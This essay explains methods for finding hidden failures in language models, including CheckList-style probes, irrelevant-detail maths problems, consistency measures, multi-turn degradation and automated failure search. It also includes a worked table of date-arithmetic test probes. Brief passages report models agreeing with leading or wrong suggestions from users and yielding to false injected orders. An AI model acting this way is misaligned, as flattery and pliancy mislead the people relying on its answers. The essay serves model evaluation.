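Researchers ran the tests on paid sentiment-analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. All three failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Google's service changed its answer for 20.8% of tweets when only a place name changed. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed on simple negations even though they were more than 90% accurate on the sentences with negation in a standard benchmark. These failures were holes in the sense used for today's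 models, because the benchmark did not reveal them.

The tests about time are the most relevant to the date assistant. For instance, a version of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions was wrong on 98% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?"

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether the method helped other people. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team had already tested its model extensively and fixed many faults that customers had reported. In the session, it thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults it had not known about.

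The second study was more controlled. Eighteen people with experience of language software spent two hours, including instructions, testing the duplicate-question model. They worked in three groups of six. One group had no guidance, another had the list of abilities, and the third had both the list and the template software.

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
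| Tests written per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list, which more than doubled the number of faults each person found. The software multiplied the cases by about 40 but added less than one further fault on average. The groups were small, and the participants rated the seriousness of their own findings, although an outsider's ratings gave nearly identical totals. The models are now old, but people probably still overlook whole categories of question when they test without a list.

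### From labels to free text

A classifier returns one of a few labels, which a program can compare instantly, but a chatbot might write the same date as "Tuesday 2 March", "2027-03-02" or a paragraph that ends with the date. An invariance test on free text therefore has to compare the dates and ignore the wording.

One solution is to restrict the answer. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied CheckList's ideas to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by telling them to reply with a single word, such as "yes" or "no". They started from 50 messages and 50 general-knowledge questions and altered each in several ways. The models behaved as expected in 60–98% of cases, depending on the alteration and the prompt.

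For the date assistant, the tester could ask for a last line containing only the date, in the form 2027-03-02. But adding such a request changes the prompt, which can itself cause failures. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) gave small open models school maths problems, preceded by worked examples in several formats. When the examples were in new formats, Meta's Llama 3 8B became much less accurate and often returned an empty answer. So it is worth running some probes without the formatting request and reading the replies.

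Random sampling can also make a rewording seem to matter when it doesn't. If the assistant answers "2 March" in three runs out of five for both the original question and a rewording, the rewording has probably made no difference, but a single run of each could easily have suggested that it had. An invariance test on a chatbot should therefore compare several runs of each wording. Larger tests can use finer measures of agreement.

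The tester also has to check that a supposedly harmless change doesn't alter the meaning. One of the spelling tests by Racharak and colleagues swapped two letters and turned "I'm so tired" into "I'm so tried", and "tried" is a real word with a different meaning. Another test changed "every Chief Justice of the United States" to "every female Chief Justice" and treated GPT-4o's new answer as possible bias, but no woman had held that office. Their negation tests produced many of the lowest scores. Under the formal rule for these tests, the answer should reverse, but one example replaces "common" with "not uncommon", which means much the same. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be faults in the tests.

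Directional tests are especially useful for free text when there is no single right answer. If a customer asks for a schedule of payment reminders and then postpones the due date by a week, the new schedule could take many forms, but no reminder should move earlier.

### A familiar problem with one detail changed

CheckList's types describe how to compare answers. To find questions that are likely to cause trouble, a tester can take a problem that the model has probably seen many times and change one detail. For example, "How many months have 28 days?" is an old riddle, and the answer is all twelve. If the question becomes "How many months in 2028 have exactly 28 days?", the answer is none, since February 2028 has 29. A model that repeats the riddle's answer will say twelve, and one that relies on the usual length of February will say one.

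Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wrote many probes of this kind for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions of each template with new names and numbers. They made another set by adding a remark to each problem that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and tested 25 models.

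The kiwi problem comes from this second set. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with an added remark that five of the kiwis are small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems and 94.9% on versions with new names and numbers, but only 63.1% when the problems included an irrelevant remark. Such remarks also lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18%. For several models, the researchers also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, into the prompt, but this mostly didn't help. They concluded that models imitate the steps of solutions they have seen instead of reasoning logically.

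Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new names and numbers lowered most models' scores a little, which they took as a sign of fragile reasoning. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues tested each model separately and found a statistically significant fall in only three of the 25. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models with a different statistical method and found a significant change in eight. Both groups also noticed that the new numbers tended to be larger. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys, while the new versions had between 100 and 500. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, and allowing for them removed the effect in four of the eight models. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their result would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they don't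 share those assumptions.

The results on problems with irrelevant remarks hold up much better. Ivanova's critique confirms that every model did significantly worse on those problems. The dispute is over whether the remarks were really irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released the problems with irrelevant remarks from its original study, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked each remark and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On those, the three models lost between zero and two points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no loss. The post argues that models were making a sensible guess that the remarks mattered, since people who mention that some fruit is small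 usually have a reason.

This objection is fair for the kiwi problem, although small kiwis still count as kiwis. It works less well for another of Apple's examples, which asks what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90. The new test's filtering is also a weakness, because a language model decided which remarks were ambiguous and may have thrown out those that mislead language models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the remarks and a second model, Claude Opus, kept 36%, but the losses were negligible with either selection.

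Other results for newer models are mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 school problems and found that irrelevant sentences caused serious trouble for GPT-4o-mini but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that irrelevant details in Bangla school problems often led Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to wrong answers. The language may explain the difference, or the details may have been easier to mistake for relevant ones. Overall, the kiwi problem no longer dependably makes leading models fail in English, but its method is still useful if the added detail is irrelevant on any reasonable reading.

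### Reversed, rare and unanswerable questions

Reversing a question can reveal whether the model has learned something in only one direction. For facts, the tester swaps the given information and the answer, so "What is the thirteenth month of the Ethiopian calendar called?" becomes "Which calendar has a month called Pagume?" For calculations, the tester starts from the answer and works back, as in "What date is 30 days before 2 March 2027?" Counting backwards is a separate calculation, so a failure here may only mean that the model is worse at it.

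Prompts that use rare instances of a common task may reveal gaps, since GPT-4 could apply the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit but not a similar formula that nobody uses. For example, people often count days across the end of February, but rarely in the year 2100. That year is still a fairly mild case, because explanations of leap years often mention it. The year 2300 is probably harder, and a less familiar calendar harder still.

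The Julian calendar, which some Orthodox churches still use, has a leap day every fourth year without exception, so it has a 29 February 2100. The Ethiopian calendar has twelve months of 30 days, followed by a thirteenth month, Pagume, of five or six days. Dates in both are easy to work out for someone who knows the rules. The Islamic calendar makes a poor probe because the start of a month can depend on who sees the new moon and where, so the tester would have to specify which rules to use.

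The last kind of probe has no answer. A good reply to "What date is 30 days after 30 February 2027?" points out that there is no such date. Golsefid distinguishes five kinds of unanswerable question, and each has an equivalent for the date assistant:

- Essential information is missing: "My notice period is 30 days. What is my last day?"
- The question cites invented evidence: "Under the 2024 calendar reform, how long is February 2027?"
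- Nobody can know yet: "How many days are there until the first person walks on Mars?"
- The question names something that doesn't exist: "Convert 2 March 2027 to the Ostrellian calendar."
- The premise is impossible, as with 30 February.

The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. All four were reliable when information was missing or the evidence was invented, but they did poorly on impossible premises, often calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. This fits the results for the car wash prompt and similar prompts, where models planned errands that could not work. Another language model graded the answers, and none of the four tested models was a leading model by the time the study appeared in August 2026.

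Every unanswerable question needs a similar answerable one. Otherwise, an assistant that refused every question about February would get full marks. "What date is 30 days after 29 February 2028?" looks just as suspicious as the question about 30 February, but 29 February 2028 exists, and the answer is 30 March 2028.

### Twelve probes for the date assistant

The following set uses all these kinds of question. Unless a probe names another calendar, it means the ordinary Gregorian one.

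| | Kind | Probe | Acceptable answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum functionality | What date is 30 days after 31 January 2027? | 2 March 2027 | 28 days reach 28 February; two remain |
| 2 | Invariance: format | What date is 30 days after 2027-01-31? | 2 March 2027 | Same as 1 |
| 3 | Invariance: rewording | An invoice dated 31 January 2027 is due 30 days after that date. When is it due? | 2 March 2027 | Same as 1 |
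| 4 | Directional | What date is 31 days after 31 January 2027? | 3 March 2027 | One day later than 1 |
| 5 | Familiar problem, detail changed | How many months in 2028 have exactly 28 days? | None | February 2028 has 29 days |
| 6 | Irrelevant detail | On 31 January 2027 a library lends a 28-page booklet for 30 days. When is it due back? | 2 March 2027 | The number of pages has no effect |
| 7 | Reversed | What date is 30 days before 2 March 2027? | 31 January 2027 | Two days back is 28 February; 28 more is 31 January |
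| 8 | Rare instance | How many days after 27 February 2100 is 1 March 2100? | Two | 2100 has no 29 February |
| 9 | Less common calendar | In the Julian calendar, how many days after 27 February 2100 is 1 March 2100? | Three | The Julian 2100 has a 29 February |
| 10 | Less common calendar | In the Ethiopian calendar, what date is 30 days after 1 Pagume 2019? | 25 Meskerem 2020 | Pagume has six days that year, so six days reach 1 Meskerem; 24 remain |
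| 11 | No answer: impossible premise | What date is 30 days after 30 February 2027? | Says that the date doesn't exist | February 2027 has 28 days |
| 12 | No single answer: ambiguous format | What date is 30 days after 03/04/2027? | Asks which format applies, or gives both dates | 3 May if the day comes first, 3 April if the month does |

The directional test checks only how two answers relate. If the assistant answered probe 1 with 1 March and probe 4 with 2 March, it would pass with both dates wrong. That is harmless here because the tester knows both correct answers, but it matters when only directional tests are available.

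Testers can use much more unusual formats than those in the table. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered maths problems in 13 ways, including laying the text out vertically. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its performance and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost far more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it also refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Customers will rarely write dates vertically, so a tester with limited time should start with the formats found in real emails.

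### Finding the edge of a hole

Suppose the assistant answers "three" to probe 8 in four runs out of five. It may be treating every fourth year as a leap year, or counting both end dates despite the wording. The tester can tell which by changing only the year in the question.

| Year in the question | Correct answer | If every fourth year were a leap year | If no century year were a leap year | If the assistant counts both end dates |
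|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2096 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2101 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The two suspected mistakes would produce the same answer for 2100 but different answers for 2101. If the assistant correctly answers "two" for 2101 and "three" for 2096, it isn't counting both ends. The leap-year rule is then the more likely cause, and the tester can try 2200 and 2300, where the assistant should fail in the same way. An answer that matches none of the columns would suggest a cause that nobody has thought of yet.

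The next neighbouring prompts keep the year 2100 but change the task. "What date comes after 28 February 2100?" should give 1 March, and "What day of the week is 1 March 2100?" should give Monday. If the assistant gets both right, the hole may be limited to counting days. The tester then tries a count that doesn't involve February, such as 30 days after 1 April 2100, which is 1 May whether or not the year is a leap year.

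The tester might end up writing: "Miscounts days when the period includes the end of February in 2100, 2200 or 2300; correct in 2000, 2096 and 2101, and elsewhere in 2100." This is much more useful to the developers than "bad at leap years", and it helps them judge how much the hole matters. A florist can probably ignore it, but a firm that manages 99-year leases can't, since a lease that began in 2001 ends in 2100.

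### Vague and leading questions

A weak probe for the same hole would be "Are you able to deal with leap years, and what should I watch out for in February 2100?" The assistant might reply, "Yes! 2100 is a century year, so take care when you count days at the end of February." This reply is true, but the same assistant could still count three days from 27 February to 1 March instead of two. Stating a rule is different from applying it, so some tests ask for both.

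Vague questions hide failures because too many answers are acceptable. They leave the content of the reply open, so the model tends to give the kind of general explanation that is common in its training data. The tester then has to decide whether the reply was good enough. The question in probe 8 is stronger because only one number passes, and the most likely mistake produces a different number.

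Leading questions also hide failures. "1 March 2100 is two days after 27 February, isn't it?" gives the answer away, so a "yes" may mean only that the model agrees with the user. Testers who know the right answer can easily make this mistake, especially when they rephrase a question after a bad reply. To check, they can suggest a wrong answer instead. If the model also agrees that the gap is three days, its first "yes" was no evidence that it knew the answer.

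Wrong suggestions can lower a model's accuracy. Golsefid added conflicting sentences to school problems, ranging from a mild "perhaps" or "consider" through hints at the wrong operation to false orders from an administrator. All four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy somewhere on this scale. This is a good reason to keep hints out of any probe meant to measure calculation, though it doesn't prove that a mild hint is enough to cause such a drop, or that a correct hint raises scores by a similar amount. It is worth testing separately whether the assistant gives in to a confident customer.

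### Why published probes wear out

Once a probe is public, the question and its answer may turn up in the next collection of web pages used for training, or a company may deliberately train its model on similar examples. A correct answer could then mean that the model has improved, or only that it was trained on this question. Web search can have the same effect without any training, as it apparently did when Perplexity's model quoted Opper's results on the car wash question.

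GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training stopped in 2021 and much worse on later ones, according to Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review. The sharp fall at that date suggests that its training data included many of the earlier problems, though the later ones might also have been harder.

A deliberate fix can also be narrow. If developers train the date assistant on the question about 2100, it may pass that probe and still fail for 2300. When a model starts to pass a well-known probe, the tester should therefore try similar prompts before concluding that the gap is closed.

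The simplest protection is to keep some probes private and make new ones regularly. Templates make it easier to produce new ones, as they did in GSM-Symbolic. For dates, a short program can choose a starting date and a number of days, write the question and calculate the answer. But it shouldn't choose entirely at random, because only about one date in 1,500 is a 29 February, and the cases most likely to fail would almost never come up. A fixed share of the questions should instead cover leap days, month ends and century years.

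However, keeping probes secret prevents others from checking them. Apple did not release its problems containing irrelevant remarks, so outsiders can't check whether those remarks were ambiguous, and a substitute set had to be built for the LessWrong post. A reasonable compromise is to publish the templates, the scoring rules and a few sample questions, and to keep back the questions that will test the next model.

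## What inconsistent answers reveal

The right answer is often unavailable or not worth the time to look up, but asking the model again is easy. If the two replies differ, something is often wrong, though some differences are harmless. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

The simplest inconsistency is when a model gives different answers to the same prompt. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a question about a cancer drug. A model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same gene. The two answers differ by one letter, and most readers would not know which to believe.

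Answers can also change when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". (An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as issuing a refund.) The invariance tests described earlier check for this kind of inconsistency.

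A model may solve a problem given in one message but fail when the user supplies the same information bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives his hourly rate, his target and finally the melting in separate messages. A model that calculates before the last message will get three hours, and it may keep that answer after the user mentions the melting.

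A model's answers to different questions may contradict each other. Suppose it says in separate conversations that the Rhine is longer than the Loire, the Loire is longer than the Rhône, and the Rhône is longer than the Rhine. We can tell that at least one of these claims is false without knowing the rivers' lengths, though we would have to look them up to find out which. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, in which they check a relation between outputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. Racharak and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should find more pages for "software" than for "software testing". Models can fail such checks, for instance by giving an example of a rule and later denying that the example fits it.

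### Measuring agreement

Suppose a tester asks a question ten times and gets one answer eight times and another twice. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The eight matching answers make 28 agreeing pairs and the other two make one, so 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%.

If the question has only one right answer, the eight-to-two split also sets a minimum for the error rate. At most eight of the ten answers can be right, so at least 20% are wrong. The true rate could be 80%, if the minority answer is right, or 100%, if both answers are wrong.

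Farquhar and colleagues use a measure called semantic entropy, which is low when the answers mostly mean the same thing and high when their meanings are spread out. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The researchers had GPT-3.5 make this judgement.
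3. Work out each group's share of the answers, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign.

If eight of ten answers share one meaning and the other two share another, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of the same answer would have an entropy of 2.30.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Pairs that agree | Semantic entropy | Share that must be wrong, if only one answer is right |
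|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 8 and 2 | 64% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 62% | 0.64 | 20% |
| 5 and 5 | 44% | 0.69 | 50% |
| All different | 0% | 2.30 | 90% |

This simple version counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. The main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which a user can't always see. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

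The tests of semantic entropy covered six open models (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral) and five sets of questions, with ten answers sampled for each question. Given a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, semantic entropy rates the right one as more certain 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 50% for chance. That makes it a useful warning, but it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order, partly because it can't detect errors the model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from the training data. The models are several generations old, and the result may not carry over to current ones.

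Consistency also matters when a system has to do the same job many times. If an agent handles a task correctly 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Researchers call the probability of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k, and it matters to a company whose agent has to serve eight customers correctly. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is almost exactly 1 for this agent over eight attempts. Pass@k may be the more useful measure for a programmer who can run all eight and keep one that works.

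### The dispute over prompt format

In 2023, small changes in prompt layout seemed able to ruin a model's performance. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the format of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks without changing the content of the instructions or worked examples. The researchers might put "Passage:" in capitals, replace the colon, alter the spacing or number the options with Roman numerals. For each task, they tried ten formats and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best.

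The median difference between prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points across Llama 2, Falcon and different numbers of worked examples. The largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Format could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

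The gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number tested, so the extreme figures are a poor guide to an ordinary user's experience. The scoring also matters, because for most of the results the researchers counted the model's most probable permitted answer as its choice, rather than having it write a reply.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity. They ran seven models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four small open models) on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded templates. Besides using the usual scoring, they let the models answer freely and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

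On school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of competition maths problems, where the ordinary scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference. This supports the argument that the variation came from rigid scoring rather than from the lack of a language model as judge.

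Hua and colleagues are right about average scores, but in their own data, results on individual questions are more sensitive to wording. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. These changes don't show up in the averages because gains and losses cancel out. If a rewording fixes five questions out of a hundred and breaks another five, accuracy stays the same, but ten users get a different result. A company comparing models can therefore worry less about templates than the 2023 paper suggested, but a tester looking for holes should still reword each probe.

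### Requests spread over several messages

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, calls to other software, school maths, table captions and summaries. They gave each instruction to 15 models in three forms: the original, the same information split over several messages, and all the pieces listed in a single message. For the split form, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece at a time. Ten runs of each combination produced more than 200,000 conversations.

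Every model did worse on every kind of task when the request was split, with an average relative fall of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries and from 90.2% to 64.3% on maths. Models that received all the pieces in one list achieved 95.1% of their score on the original requests, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. The comparison favoured the split conversations in one respect, because they ended as soon as the model produced a correct answer, however many attempts it had made.

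The paper attributes most of the fall to unreliability and only a little to lost ability. It measures ability by the score near the top of the ten runs (the 90th percentile), which fell by 16%. It measures unreliability by the gap between that score and the one near the bottom (the 10th percentile), which rose by 112%. But these definitions partly decide the result. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that goes from ten successes to seven keeps a perfect score for ability, while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. The figures still show that the models often solved the same split request in one conversation and failed it in another, which is a different problem from never being able to solve it.

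Earlier turns seem to keep hurting a model's performance even after the user restates the whole request. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the request was split across turns, 76.6% when the user finished by restating everything, and 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then build on their own mistakes. They advise users to ask the model for a summary of everything the user has said so far and take it to a new conversation.

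Making the model less random doesn't eliminate this unreliability. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Lowering it from one to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but unreliability on split requests was still about 30 points with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Some randomness remains even at zero, for example from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

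Splitting doesn't always hurt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well two sentences at a time as they did all at once. A model can translate each pair without the text that follows, whereas the melting snowballs change the whole answer.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blaming a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it rather than a lack of ability or reliability in the models. This is plausible when the first message is incomplete, because the model has to guess whether the user wants an answer now or is still explaining. The cause makes little difference to the user, though, who gets the wrong answer either way.

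Newer models have the same weakness, but the evidence is more limited. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python. The article doesn't list the models or give their individual scores. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found losses on questions that require several facts, both with and without document search. Splitting a question also changed which documents the search returned, so some of the loss came from the search rather than the language model.

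Two other studies followed whole conversations instead of splitting one request. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, and the judge in *ToolTurns* didn't have access to some of the earlier evidence, so neither study isolates the effect of the conversation.

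### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Inconsistency does more harm when a model acts on its answers. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an airline's AI agent receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Two customers in identical circumstances could get opposite decisions.

To measure this, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If approving the refund is correct and the agent approves it in three of five runs, the task scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

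The measure distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. One that has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task scores 0.04, given enough runs to measure it precisely. Developers can find the tasks that the consistent agent fails and either fix the failures or send those tasks to a person, whereas the other agent could fail on any task.

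Rabanser and colleagues applied this and 11 other measures to 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The measures cover consistency, robustness to changes in wording or software, whether an agent can predict its own failures, and the harm it does when it breaks a rule. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because luck would sometimes give it four or five successes, or one or none.

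Outcome consistency was low across all the models, including the latest. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

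Paraphrasing the instructions had little effect on most leading models' accuracy on τ-bench, but it sharply lowered the accuracy of several on GAIA. τ-bench covers customer service, where there are only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading may do little harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead an agent researching on the open web to start a completely different search. This comparison uses average accuracy, so it could miss changed outcomes on many individual tasks.

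Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. After each task, the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA their ratings were no better than older models' at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. On τ-bench, most models' ratings did this no better than chance, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

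### Does inconsistency mark a hole?

Checking whether a model's answers agree is an unreliable way to tell where the model has holes and where it is sound.

Users want answers that are consistent and right, but such answers don't show how the model produced them. A model that guesses birthplaces from surnames, for example, will consistently be right about famous Swedes with Swedish surnames.

Repeating a question doesn't expose errors that a model makes every time. These may be the most dangerous errors, because a user who double-checks by asking again will feel reassured. In Wunderlich's repeated car-wash test, 33 of the 48 models that failed at least once were wrong every time, so checking for disagreement between runs would have missed them.

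Other kinds of inconsistency can expose some of what repetition misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice about the car wash, for example, looked perfectly stable until the instructions around the question changed. A model may also contradict itself by recommending walking but agreeing, when asked directly, that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A tester could spot that contradiction without having written down an acceptable answer first.

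Answers can differ without any of them being wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" other times. The grouping step treated these as different meanings because the year doesn't imply the exact date, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Longer replies vary even more. One biography may start with a person's family and the next with their career, so the researchers broke biographies into separate claims before testing them. Variation can also be useful, as when someone asks for party ideas and wants a different list each time.

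Disagreement between answers is most useful when the answers are wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked the same model what the protein STARD10 does, one answer involved cell movement, another the exchange of genetic material and a third the breakdown of fats. The correct answer is that it transports fats. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to doubt it, but seeing all three makes it fairly obvious that the model is guessing.

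Inconsistent answers about an obscure protein don't necessarily reveal a hole, since the model may be just as inconsistent about every obscure protein. When answers disagree, the next step is to ask about closely related topics and look up the right answers.

A consistency score can also hide guessing. Rabanser's formula uses only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a task gets the top score for consistency. Semantic entropy would be at its maximum for the same five answers. It therefore helps to record the model's answers as well as whether it passed.

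Taking the most common answer doesn't replace checking it. It helps when the model is usually right but makes things worse when the model is usually wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the car-wash question right in four of Wunderlich's ten runs. A user who asked once had a 40% chance of good advice, while one who asked ten times and followed the majority would have been wrongly told to walk.

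## Automated searches for failures

Hand-written probes only test what their author thinks of. The tester of the date assistant tried the year 2100 because leap years already looked suspicious, and would have missed a fault that nobody suspected, perhaps in dates written with Roman numerals. A list of abilities to test helps, as it did in the CheckList study, but someone still has to think of the entries.

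An automated search replaces some of this guesswork with a loop. One language model writes a question and works out the answer, the model under test replies, and a program records whether it failed. The search then uses the results so far to choose what to ask next. If the date assistant fails on a Julian date, the next prompt might use another Julian date, and the search asks fewer questions on topics the assistant handles well. People still choose the starting questions, the model that writes new ones and the rule for choosing among them, so the search still depends on some of their guesses.

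### Broad and local search

In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a search that aims to find failure modes as well as individual failures. It first tests the model on questions from an existing benchmark until the model has failed on a few. These failures become the roots of two trees, in which each new question branches off from an earlier one.

One tree is for broad search. The program groups the questions so far by topic, takes the most typical question from each group, and prompts the question-writing model (the generator) to write a question on a different topic from all of them. The other tree is for local search, where the generator changes a detail in an earlier question, such as a name or number, much as a tester writes neighbours of a failed probe.

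Before each new question, the program chooses between broad and local search by giving each a priority:

priority = E/n + β√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of questions this kind of search has produced so far, E is the number of those the model failed, and N is the total number of questions from both kinds of search. E/n is the failure rate. The other term is a bonus for the kind of search the program has tried less, and β sets the size of the bonus.

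Suppose β is 0.5. Local search has produced 12 questions and 6 failures, while broad search has produced 3 questions and 1 failure.

- Local: 6/12 + 0.5√(ln 15 / 12) = 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74
- Broad: 1/3 + 0.5√(ln 15 / 3) = 0.33 + 0.48 = 0.81

The program searches broadly even though local search has the better record, because three questions are too few to judge by. If the model answers the new question correctly, the priority of broad search drops to 0.67 and the program switches to local search. If the model fails, the priority rises to 0.92 and the program searches broadly again. The same formula then chooses which earlier question in the tree to build on.

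The generator, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, can search the web or run Python code to find the correct answer instead of relying on memory. If its code still fails after three more attempts, the program discards the question. GPT-5.2 also judges the tested model's reply by comparing it with the stored answer.

### From failure cases to failure modes

GPT-5.2 writes a short description of each error, because sorting failures by subject would put all the chemistry questions together, whether the model had misread the question or got the arithmetic wrong. A second program turns the question and description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar lists, and a clustering program looks for dense groups.

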